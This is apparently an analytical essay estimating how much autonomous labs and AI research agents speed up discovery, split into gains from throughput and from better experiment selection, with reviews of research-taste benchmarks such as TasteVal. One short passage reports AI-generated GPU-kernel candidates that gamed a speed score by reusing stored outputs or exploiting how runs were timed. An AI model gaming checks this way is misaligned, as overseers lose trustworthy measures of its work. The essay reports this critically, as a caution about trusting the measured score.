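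A laboratory can estimate how much time false passes add to its schedule. Suppose one candidate in 100 is good, and a quick test passes 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. In 1,000 tests, nine good candidates and about 50 bad ones pass. If a person needs half a week to check each pass properly, the checks take about 30 weeks. If the tests take 12 weeks, running them six times as fast shortens the work from 42 weeks to 32. Cutting the share of bad candidates that pass to 1% would leave about 19 passes to check, and the work would take less than 22 weeks even at the original testing speed.

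Better selection could also reduce the checking by sending fewer bad candidates to the test, but only if the algorithm has some source of information besides the test. An algorithm that learns from the test alone looks for any candidates that pass, including those that pass only because of flaws in the test, so a faster search can also find false successes faster.

*Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, a preprint from January 2026, reports that the output of MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for predicting materials, also includes known disordered compounds misidentified as new ordered ones. The review that describes LineOne repeats the original claim that the A-Lab produced 41 new compounds.

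### Splitting headline claims

When a headline claim comes without a breakdown, a rough calculation can often bound the share due to throughput or selection. In February 2024, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported on a laboratory that optimizes catalytic reactions. According to Axios, it yielded more information in five days than researchers typically gain in six months, which is about 36 times as long. A machine can run all 168 hours of the week and a person works perhaps 40, which accounts for a factor of about 4. That leaves a factor of roughly 9 for quicker experiments, smaller samples, better analysis and better choices together. If quicker experiments accounted for a factor of 3, which is a guess, selection and analysis would contribute another 3. None of these numbers is an acceleration factor, because the claim is about the amount of information gained,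 not the time to reach a target.

In 2025, the same group reported flow experiments, in which the ingredients run continuously through narrow tubes, that collect at least ten times as much data. Usually, the system sets one mixture, waits for the reaction to settle and then measures it. In the newer method, it keeps changing the mixture and measures throughout. This increases throughput and may also improve selection, because the algorithm has more data to learn from. Selection probably doesn't become ten times better, though, since neighbouring readings come from nearly identical mixtures and partly repeat each other.

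The protein work by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, announced in February 2026, depended even more on throughput. OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory, aimed at making proteins outside living cells more cheaply. Over six rounds and about 36,000 reactions, the cost fell to 40% below the best earlier result. A person who prepared 100 reactions a day would need almost a year just to run them. Riddle similarly describes the purpose of such laboratories as taking over researchers' most laborious and time-consuming tasks.

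Six rounds of about 6,000 reactions each resembles the case of the 60 test chambers, where capacity is plentiful but time is limited. The model had only five chances to learn from results before its last choice. Its knowledge of biochemistry may have helped a great deal, but the 40% saving doesn't measure how much, because it is relative to an earlier recipe rather than to another way of choosing 36,000 reactions. A standard statistical design with the same number of reactions might have saved 10%, or the same 40%.

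A reference campaign, in which the same robots run experiments chosen by a specialist, would settle such questions. Suppose the full system reaches a target 36 times as fast as a person working by hand, and the reference campaign reaches it 18 times as fast. Then throughput accounts for a factor of 18 and selection for a factor of 2. Few laboratories run a reference campaign, presumably because it takes robot time and doesn't produce a headline result.

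### From idea to product

The largest claims concern the whole path from idea to product. IFP's *Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a policy essay, gives an average of 20 years for a new material to go from laboratory to deployment. It argues that autonomous laboratories can compress years of research into weeks or months, which may well be true of the search for a promising material. But if that search takes two of the 20 years, making it six times faster would shorten the total only to 18.3 years, and even an instant search would leave 18.

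There seems to be no documented case of an autonomous laboratory shortening the whole path to a finished product. IFP calls the existing systems proofs of concept, and Axios described custom set-ups that mostly run easily automated experiments. Materials laboratories adopted closed loops in the late 2010s, so a project that started then and took the average time would still be under way. Even once a product is finished, showing that the laboratory saved time would require a comparison, such as with a similar material that went through the same stages without an autonomous laboratory.

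The long stretch after discovery is a recognized problem. NREL's *AI Could Help Bridge Valley of Death for New Materials* describes a workshop the US laboratory held in May 2025, where over 50 specialists considered how autonomous systems might help move discoveries into industry. Part of the time after discovery goes to more experiments. A drug or pesticide made in a flask needs a process that works at production scale, and chemists find it by varying temperatures, solvents and quantities, much as they did in the original search. The University of Liverpool's *Meet the indefatigable mobile robotic process chemist!* (2026) presents a robot for this late stage, which the team calls crucial but laborious.

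If selection methods worked there too, they would raise $p$, which under Amdahl's law shortens the timeline more than raising $A$ does. For example, if searchable experiments made up six of the 20 years instead of two, a sixfold gain would reduce the total to 15 years.

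## What carries over from laboratory search to AI research

Most AI experiments consist of changing some code, training a model and measuring how well it does. Software can handle all three steps, with no reagents to order or jammed racks to clear. Experiments that better selection could save may therefore take up a larger share of an AI project than of a materials project, which would raise $p$ in Amdahl's law. The search itself also differs, in some ways that increase the benefit of better selection and others that reduce it.

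| | Laboratory campaign | AI research | Laboratory speedups are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed list of settings | Any idea that someone can turn into code | Too low for an excellent researcher, too high for a standard algorithm |
| Target | One measured property | Several, often disputed | Too high |
| Cost per experiment | Roughly equal | Can differ a millionfold | Too low |
| Result that counts | Usually the laboratory's own measurement | Often a much larger run later | Too high |

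### How the search problems differ

The chemists in the game by Shields and colleagues chose from 1,728 recipes. An AI researcher can change the data, the model's design or its learning rule, and nobody can list all the options. Most random edits to a training program would break it or achieve nothing, so skill has a much larger advantage over chance than it does with a list of recipes. Standard algorithms can't easily gain this advantage. Bayesian optimization relies on distances between options, such as 150 °C and 160 °C, but there is no clear way to measure the distance between a new way of filtering data and a new learning rule. *AIM* (2026), which presents an automated research system, treats organizing a growing pool of ideas and deciding which ones merit costly experiments as central problems.

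The target is also harder to define in AI research. AI companies want models that write good code, answer truthfully and run cheaply, but researchers disagree about how to measure and weigh these qualities. An algorithm that optimizes a single score may find changes that improve only that score. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation* describes an automated search for faster graphics-chip programs in which some candidates looked fast only because they reused stored outputs or exploited details of how they were timed. The team needed stricter checks before it could count measured speed as progress. Checking takes time, as it did with the A-Lab's false passes, and a research speedup measured by the score alone leaves that time out.

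AI experiments vary enormously in how much computing power they use. A five-minute test on one chip uses about a millionth as much as an eight-hour run on 10,000 chips. A researcher who finds a way to answer a question with the small test instead of the large run saves nearly all the computing power. Acceleration factors miss this saving because they count experiments, and the number of experiments stays the same.

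Small runs save computing power only if their results hold at large scale. Suppose it takes 100 units of computing power to find a change that helps in small runs and another 100 to test it in a large run, and half of these changes still help at large scale. Each useful change then takes 400 units on average.

| Improvement | Units per useful change | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 1 |
| Search among small runs is six times as fast | 233 | 1.7 |
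| Researchers can tell which small results will hold, and run the large test only on those | 300 | 1.3 |
| Both | 133 | 3.0 |

In this example, an acceleration factor of 6 among small runs gives a speedup of only 1.7, because the large tests still take as much computing power as before. Knowing which small results to trust, a skill that laboratory benchmarks rarely measure, raises the speedup to 3.

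*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test with a similar gap between quick and final results. AI agents had four hours on one chip to improve a training algorithm, and could check their ideas against a quick substitute measure as often as they liked. The researchers then ran the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the result on a measure the agents could not use. Of 290 attempts on ten algorithms, 124 scored worse than the original code. Misleading quick tests probably explain only some of these failures, since others could come from faulty code or weak ideas.

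### Tuning training settings

Hyperparameter tuning, or choosing the settings of a training run, is the part of AI research most like a laboratory campaign. These settings include the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, and the number of layers. As in a laboratory, researchers set a range for each setting in advance and then search at random or with Bayesian optimization.

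*Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning* (Turner, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 2020 competition in which 65 teams entered optimizers to tune conventional machine-learning models on 60 hidden problems. Each optimizer had 128 trials per problem, in 16 rounds of eight. Random search would have needed 15,512 trials to match the winner's average score, which gives an acceleration factor of 121. Nine existing software packages, used with their default settings, had factors between 1.2 and 21.5. Their median was 7.6, within the typical laboratory range of 4 to 10.

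The winner's very large factor is partly due to a strict target, as in some of the laboratory benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is a single random guess and 100 is the best known result, the winner scored 93.5 and random search scored 75.8 with the same number of trials. Each method's factor also uses that method's own score as the target, so dividing 121 by 21.5 doesn't give the winner's speedup over the best package.

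The competition left out early stopping, in which software ends a training run if the model is learning poorly. Turner and colleagues name it as a promising extension. Suppose a researcher wants to compare 16 settings and a full run takes 16 hours, so that training all of them to the end takes 256 hours. The researcher could instead train all 16 for one hour, then continue the best eight to the second hour, the best four to the fourth, the best two to the eighth and the best one to the end. This takes 16 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 8, or 48 hours, 5.3 times less. Like other quick tests, an early score can mislead, because a run with a low learning rate may start slowly and finish ahead.

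AI companies may already have made much of this gain. The major cloud platforms offered tuning tools by 2020, and many good packages are free. Companies with enormous computing bills have presumably adopted whatever works for them, although in a survey that Turner and colleagues cite, only 7% of papers at a leading 2019 conference and 6% at one in 2020 used anything beyond grids, random search or tuning by hand. If a company's optimizer is already eight times as fast as random search, multiplying its future progress by eight would count the same gain twice.

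Default settings also contain the results of past tuning. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) tested a language model as a tuning adviser for models trained on tabular data. The adviser's apparent advantage, needing few trials, came from the default settings it started with. Classical search starting from the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then moved ahead.

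Results from tuning language models are similar. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for tuning a small language model. The researchers ran each method three times, with 24 hours of training time per run, divided into five-minute trials. Most methods could vary only 14 settings, but one language-model agent could rewrite the training code. The table shows the best loss, a measure of prediction error, averaged across runs.

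| Method | Loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 |
| Language model choosing settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Language model rewriting code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization | 0.9768 |
| Classical optimizer, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing 30% of trials | 0.9739 |

TPE lowered the loss nearly four times as much as random search in the same time, partly because only 11% of its trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% of the random ones. The code-writing agent had far more options than TPE but did no better, and with the smaller Qwen model it was clearly worse. The hybrid did best, much as in the laboratory campaigns that combined a language model with an optimizer.

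### Speeding up training code

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Data Science Dojo reports 69.61-fold for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.

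The 52 is how many times faster the code runs, which makes it closer to an enhancement factor than to an acceleration factor. These numbers shouldn't be read as research speedups. Anthropic warns that the 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real-world training.

A skilled person who achieves a 4-fold speedup, or two doublings, in four to eight hours takes roughly two to four hours per doubling. A 52-fold speedup is 5.7 doublings, which would take that person 11 to 23 hours at the same pace, and probably longer because the easy savings come first. If Claude needed two hours, which is a guess, it would be about 6 to 11 times as fast as the person. That advantage would reflect quick programming and many attempts as well as good choices.

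The test is still strong evidence that AI systems are now better than skilled people at improving a program toward a fixed score, but it is weaker evidence about research taste, because people chose the goal and the measure.

### Better choices or more attempts

To isolate the effect of experiment selection, researchers have to give two versions of a loop the same number of trials. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, using eight chips for ten minutes. Ten agents with different specialities, such as model design, proposed changes to the code. They could read a shared record of earlier changes, scores and crashes in one run, but in the other they saw the current best score and not the record.

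With access to a record of past results, the agents found 16 improvements in 200 trials and lowered the loss from 1.0810 to 1.0731. Without it, they found three improvements, lowered the loss only to 1.0774, and made no progress in the last 125 trials. Access to the record therefore made the total reduction in loss 2.2 times as large.

Part of that benefit came from avoiding trials that would time out. Without the record, 61.5% of trials hit the evaluation time limit, compared with 19% with it. That left at most 77 usable trials without the record and 162 with it. About 4% of the former and 10% of the latter were improvements, so the agents with the record also seem to have chosen better among changes that could work. However, Ning and colleagues ran each version only once, and a simple warning about the time limit might have provided some of the same benefit.

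More attempts added much less. Extending the run with the record from 200 trials to 900 increased the total gain by only 12%. Ten parallel agents did save calendar time, completing 18 trials an hour compared with about two for a single agent. Comparing them over equal time would have given the ten agents an eightfold advantage in throughput, before counting any difference in which trials they chose.

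Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, also held the number of attempts fixed. GPT-5 proposed 240 ideas for training a small language model, either all without feedback or in three rounds of 80 with access to the results of earlier rounds. The best idea produced with feedback was clearly better than the best produced without it.

In a longer search, Claude Opus 4.5 reduced the time needed to train the model to a set standard from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a 1.8-fold speedup. The best human solution on a public leaderboard took 2.1 minutes, a 17-fold speedup. On a second task, improving a small model's mathematics, the same kind of search raised accuracy from 48% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course. Si and colleagues didn't test whether any of the changes would help larger models.

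In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, Li (2026) compared random search with two language-model agents that designed systems for detecting collisions in dashcam video. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, while random search had reached 0.965. Random search was still at 0.975 after 100 experiments, so the acceleration factor is above 2. But Li started counting after fixing four bugs, by which time the agents had already run more than 7,000 experiments, a head start that random search didn't have.

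Li also drew configurations at random from the agents' own proposals, and the best of 50 scored 0.988, slightly above the agents' result in their original order. Much of the value therefore seems to lie in which configurations made the list, as it did when chemists narrowed the ligands to 12. (The pool includes later proposals, which the agents made with more results to go on, so the order may matter more than this suggests.)

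### More room for good choices, or less to learn from

One view is that laboratory speedups understate what better selection could do in AI research, because a good idea can improve results more than any amount of tuning. In Li's experiments, the choice of model design explained 94% of the variation in scores, and the settings within a design explained the other 6%.

Chi and colleagues found a similar pattern. On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect score is 1. Attempts that changed how the model learns averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Higher reasoning effort raised the share of attempts that made such changes from 8% to 64%, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196, although every agent had the same four hours on one chip. Better thinking can therefore partly replace extra experiments, at least when agents start from a low level. A search can also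 stop far short of ideas that people have already found, as the human record of 2.1 minutes in the test by Si and colleagues shows.

The opposing view is that an algorithm can learn less from open-ended research. When a new learning rule fails, the idea may be wrong, the code may contain a bug or the learning rate may not suit the rule, and the failure reveals little about unrelated ideas. In *DAGLoop*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to learn more from each result by removing individual design decisions and testing what changes. They report substantial improvements on dozens of tasks, but each removal test also uses computing power.

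Learning from scores can narrow the search. Si and colleagues trained a language model to propose ideas that scored well, and the average score rose but the best score didn't. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch were versions of the same two simple changes. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave an agent the data and starting methods from published AI papers but withheld the papers' solutions. The agent, using GPT-5, improved on the starting methods in only one of 15 evaluations. Its faults included overconfidence in weak hypotheses, which is a failure of selection. Yet in one run it beat the published solution to a task, so a low success rate didn't rule out an excellent result.

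These views are compatible if one describes a laboratory optimizer and the other a researcher with superhuman taste. The optimizer starts with almost no knowledge and has to use each result to predict others, so it should lose much of its advantage outside tuning. The researcher would already know much about why training methods work and could rule out most bad ideas without testing them. A larger space of ideas would mostly give that researcher more good ideas to find, so the factors of 4 to 10 from laboratories aren't an upper limit.

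These results don't support a much larger number either. In the comparison that best separates selection from throughput, learning from past results roughly doubled the gain, but the baseline was agents without a record of those results rather than skilled people. The larger figures come from loops that optimize a fixed score, and *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* points out that such tests exclude open-ended research. A forecast of a 100-fold gain from research taste therefore has to rest mainly on an estimate of how well an AI system could judge ideas before testing them.

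## Tests of how well AI systems judge research

A researcher who can tell good ideas from bad ones without testing them can skip the experiments on the bad ones. The number of experiments saved depends on how often the researcher is right and how rare good ideas are.

### From accuracy to experiments saved

Suppose a share $b$ of ideas work, and a predictor is right about any idea, good or bad, with probability $a$. If a team runs only the ideas that the predictor approves, the share of its experiments that succeed is

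$$\frac{ab}{ab + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

If 20 of 100 ideas work, a predictor that is right 77% of the time approves about 15 of the 20 good ideas and 18 of the 80 bad ones. If the team tests only the approved ideas, about 46% of its experiments succeed, 2.3 times the 20% success rate without the predictor.

| Accuracy | Experiments that succeed | Experiments per success | Gain | Ideas needed per success |
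|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 20% | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 64% | 31% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| 77% | 46% | 2.2 | 2.3 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The calculation assumes that ideas are plentiful, because an imperfect predictor rejects some good ones. It also assumes that every good idea is equally valuable and every experiment requires the same resources. The equal-value assumption matters most. In the chemistry game, a predictor biased against trying the winning ligand, as the experts were, would have saved many experiments but missed the best recipes.

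Rarer successes raise the gain from perfect judgment much more than the gain from good judgment. If one idea in 50 works, a perfect predictor gives a 50-fold gain, but one that is right 77% of the time gives only 3.2. As good ideas become rarer, the gain approaches $a/(1-a)$, which is 3.3 for an accuracy of 77%. A tenfold gain therefore needs an accuracy of at least 91%, and a 100-fold gain needs 99%. (A predictor that also knows how sure it is can do better than this, because the team can run only the ideas it is surest about.)

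Many published tests instead measure how often a predictor picks the better of two ideas. An accuracy of 77% on that task improves selection less, because the choice makes no difference when both ideas work or both fail. If one idea in five works and the predictor picks between two random ideas, its pick works 29% of the time, a 1.4-fold gain. A knockout tournament among eight ideas would raise the gain to 2.6-fold if the predictor's errors were independent. They probably aren't, since an idea that wrongly looks good in one comparison will tend to look good in the next.

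### Predicting results

The figures of 77% and 64% come from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and tested whether a system could predict which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and connected it to a search tool for earlier papers. It predicted the winner correctly for 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

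Twenty-five researchers in language processing also judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each topic. A majority vote of the five was right on 22 pairs, or 49%. The best person on each topic was picked afterwards from the same answers, and between them these individuals were right on 27. The system was right on 29, clearly better than the vote but only two pairs ahead of the best individuals. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each judgment, far less than most people would spend before committing to a project.

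Pairs are easy to collect from published papers, but researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues checked that their system wasn't just favouring the newer idea. They also tested it on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, and it got 21 right (64%). That result is more relevant to a team with untested ideas, although the sample is too small to rule out guessing.

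Those unpublished projects came from a study that compared research ideas written by a language model with ideas written by experts. Other researchers then carried out the ideas, spending an average of 103 hours on each. According to *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), expert reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones, but this advantage disappeared after the ideas were carried out. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) says the advantage narrowed. In either case, reviewers' opinions of an untested idea are a poor substitute for its result, so tests that use real results deserve more weight.

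Wen and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models without special training did no better than guessing when choosing between two research ideas. That finding is now out of date. It was probably too harsh even then, because they asked each question twice with the ideas in swapped order and counted any change of answer as an error. Under that rule, random guessing would have scored 25% rather than 50%.

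Models from late 2026 do clearly better than chance at a related task, predicting how a change to machine-learning code will affect its score. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested five of them on 269 such changes. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about the direction of the effect 82% of the time, and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, 69%. All five underestimated the large effects.

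The formula above gives a gain of 2.7 for 82% when one idea in five works. That is probably too high, because the researchers had asked for changes that would make the score worse in half of the cases, whereas a real team has to sort through ideas that somebody hoped would help. Opus 5.5's predictions also explained only 49% of the variation in results. The researchers estimate that running the idea it ranked highest from a large set would yield about 70% of the improvement that the best idea would. No people took this test, so it doesn't show whether 82% is better than an expert would score.

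Training models specifically to judge research may still help. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past comparisons of research ideas matched or beat much larger general-purpose models.

Access to past results seems to matter more than the choice of model. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of real experiments on training and running language models. They asked a model to rank untried changes, with or without earlier records from the same project. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance, the records raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77. In one project they tried 13 models, and the weakest model with the records ranked changes better than the strongest model without them.

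The effect on the research itself was smaller. When the model chose 24 experiments over several rounds, starting with the records raised the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and starting with records from other projects raised it by 11.6%. A senior researcher's taste presumably also consists partly of remembered results, so comparing a person who has worked on a project for years with a model that has just read its description tests memory as well as judgment.

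### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested how well Claude models choose the next step in the middle of a research project. From its own researchers' sessions with Claude between January and March 2026, it picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a direction that led nowhere useful before the session got back on track. Various Claude models saw the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual step was better. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the suggestion from the best model of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, 64% of the time.

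Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than the company's researchers. Anthropic itself says that the comparison isn't like-for-like. When it ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step had been strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

Those two results allow a rough correction. If weak and strong moments were equally common, and the 20% figure applied to Mythos Preview, its suggestions would win about 42% of the time overall. It would match the researchers only if weak moments made up more than two thirds of the total.

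Hindsight also biases the judge. The judge knew that the detour had failed but had to guess where the model's suggestion would have led, because nobody had carried it out. A suggestion can therefore win because its problems never appeared. At the strong moments, the bias favors the researcher, because the judge knew that the researcher's step had worked. Running both steps would remove the bias but would require repeating part of each session.

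The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because every model was tested on the same moments. It suggests that models were getting better at spotting when a line of work was about to fail. With 129 moments, though, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

### Agreement with people

Some tests avoid running experiments by scoring a model on how well it agrees with researchers. *TastyBench* uses citation speed, the rate at which a paper gathers citations after publication. The test used 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models. Models judged pairs of these papers from short summaries, and the resulting ranking was compared with the papers' citation speeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly.

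The team calls citation speed a flawed measure. A paper can collect citations because its topic is fashionable or its authors are famous, and neither makes its experiments a better use of computing power. No human experts tried to rank the papers, so the team concluded only that the models lacked superhuman taste, not that they were worse than people. The models are also about a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

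Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with the research that people went on to do, instead of using citations as the measure. They gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science, collected more than 90,000 research proposals, and measured how closely these resembled papers published between January and August 2026. The human baseline was how closely those papers resembled one another. The proposals reached 26% of that baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas. The agents often picked the same problems as people but rarely the same concrete approach.

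These numbers are recent, but the models included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the numbers don't represent the best systems of the time. The human authors could also build on work that appeared during 2026, which the agents could not access.

Even a perfect version of such a test couldn't reveal superhuman taste. Suppose experts pick the better of two ideas 60% of the time, as the best individuals did in Wen and colleagues' study. A model that was always right would agree with them only 60% of the time, while a model that copied all their choices, mistakes included, would agree 100% of the time. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) has the same limit because it scores models by their agreement with researchers on AI safety proposals.

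A low score is hard to interpret for the same reason. Proposals that matched no human paper could have been brilliant or bad. Zhong and colleagues had experts review some of the proposals without knowing who had written them, and the experts rated the unmatched ones lowest. This suggests that most of the unmatched proposals were weaker, but the ratings are again opinions about untested ideas.

### When the choice decides what runs

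Kanke avoided that difficulty by having every idea tested. Six models from late 2026 each read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. They ranked each set of five, and a separate agent then attempted all 415 experiments. Three AI auditors judged which experiment in each set turned out to be the most valuable. The proposing model had ranked that experiment first 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick.

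That is an apparent gain of 1.9, but taking whichever experiment the model wrote down first worked about as well. The model's ranking was better by three percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. The models tended to write the obvious experiments first and then rank them in roughly the order they wrote them. They may therefore show some taste in which experiments they propose first, while deliberate ranking adds little. Kanke had no human baseline, and two of the three auditors were among the models tested.

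A test can measure how much computing power better selection saves only if the selection determines which experiments are run. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, using an agent that had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At every step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs. In the reference runs it executed one of them at random, and in the other runs a language model read the candidates and chose which one to execute. The runs where the model chose took 14.9 hours to reach the reference runs' 24-hour score, which made them 1.6 times as fast.

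A second version of the chooser ran quick pilot experiments before deciding. The pilots took time, so this version was slower at first and needed 15.5 hours to reach the same score, but its final score was higher.

| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Final score (1 = best published result) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A language model's judgment | 0.711 |
| Judgment after pilot experiments | 0.729 |
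| Running all 15 and keeping the best, with only one counted | 0.748 |

The last row shows that perfect foresight about each step would not have taken the agent very far. Pilot experiments already achieved about 70% of the possible gain, and closing most of the remaining gap to the best published results would have required better candidates. A stronger model might supply them, since the agent and its chooser were both Qwen3.6-27B, which is fairly small. The reference was also a random pick rather than an expert's.

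### Experts and models with the same computing power

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared skilled people and algorithms choosing experiments under the same conditions, a comparison that most of the laboratory studies lack. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The person or model being tested described each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote and ran the code without knowing whether the request came from a human. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one chip, and the final score came from data that the person or model could not see.

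The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours beforehand reading about their problem's field, and barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main result is a compute multiplier, the model's acceleration factor over the best expert, measured in computing hours instead of experiments. The target is the worse of the model's and the expert's final scores.

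| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.7 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Best human expert on each problem | 1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16 to 0.54 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.14 |

This is the best evidence so far that an AI system can choose experiments better than experts, at least on a given problem. Older assessments of AI research taste are now unreliable, because the leading models' multiplier doubled about every three months after GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025. The gain over a typical expert is presumably larger than 2.3, because the baseline is the best of about three people on each problem. However, the 2.3 figure is somewhat indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0,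 and converted the result using an estimate of how Opus 5.0 compares with the experts.

A multiplier of 2.3 falls between the middle estimate (1.5) and the high estimate (4) for laboratory algorithms over experts. As in the laboratory, the advantage looks much smaller when measured by the quality of the final result. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14.

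Each problem came with a quick and reliable score, which suited the models. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method, so the model had to judge its own progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see the score. But much real AI research has no such score, and halving Opus 5.5's multiplier would erase most of its lead.

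The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either. Most submissions combined known methods, so the multiplier measures skill at selecting and combining existing ideas. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anything more original. Forecasts of very large gains from superhuman taste depend on a kind of originality that was not observed in this test.

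More thinking between experiments may replace some computing. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while an experiment ran, for up to 200,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), it reached the same score with about 1.4 times less computing. The interval for this factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no gain.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive test of research taste would give several choosers the same starting code, computing budget and coding agent. The choosers would include a random pick from a shared list of ideas, skilled researchers, similar researchers with AI advice, and AI systems alone. Each would select the experiments to run, and the organizers would measure progress at the end in a way that nobody could tune against. The goal would have to be broad, such as making a language model cheaper to train, so that the test also measured how well each chooser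 picked problems. The final measurement would be a training run much larger than any the choosers could do within their budget, because many small-scale improvements disappear at large scale.

TasteVal uses equal computing, a shared coder and a hidden final score, but it fixes the problem in advance, is limited to one chip, and includes neither random choosers nor experts with AI advice. The study by Foster and colleagues includes random choosers but no people. Kanke proposes a related study in which agents and human researchers divide a fixed budget among their own ideas and revise the plan as results come in. Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. Ordinary practice at AI companies had not provided a substitute as of early 2026. According to Kanke, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed four companies and saw no sign that any company depended on agents for decisions about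 research priorities or budgets.

Adding problems would narrow TasteVal's interval more than adding attempts at each one, because the interval is wide mainly due to variation in the multiplier between problems, often by a factor of ten or more. If the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, estimating the multiplier to within about 25% would take nine times as many, or roughly 70. An expert attempt in TasteVal cost about $9,100, mostly in salary, so two attempts at each of 70 problems would cost about $1.3 million. The large training runs at the end would be extra and could easily cost more than everything else combined.

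## How forecasters turn research taste into faster AI progress

TasteVal measured AI judgment on single research problems, but forecasters want to know how much faster a whole company would make progress with that level of judgment. The AI Futures Project has published two models that try to estimate this, one in April 2025 to support its AI 2027 scenario and a more mathematical one in December 2025. Most of the inputs are subjective estimates, and the results depend heavily on a few of them.

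### Why AI 2027 depends on taste

Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a superhuman coder, an AI that programs as well as the company's best engineer, works 30 times as fast, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. They guess that coding would go about 100 times as fast, but research as a whole only five times as fast. Experiments would still take time to run, and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next.

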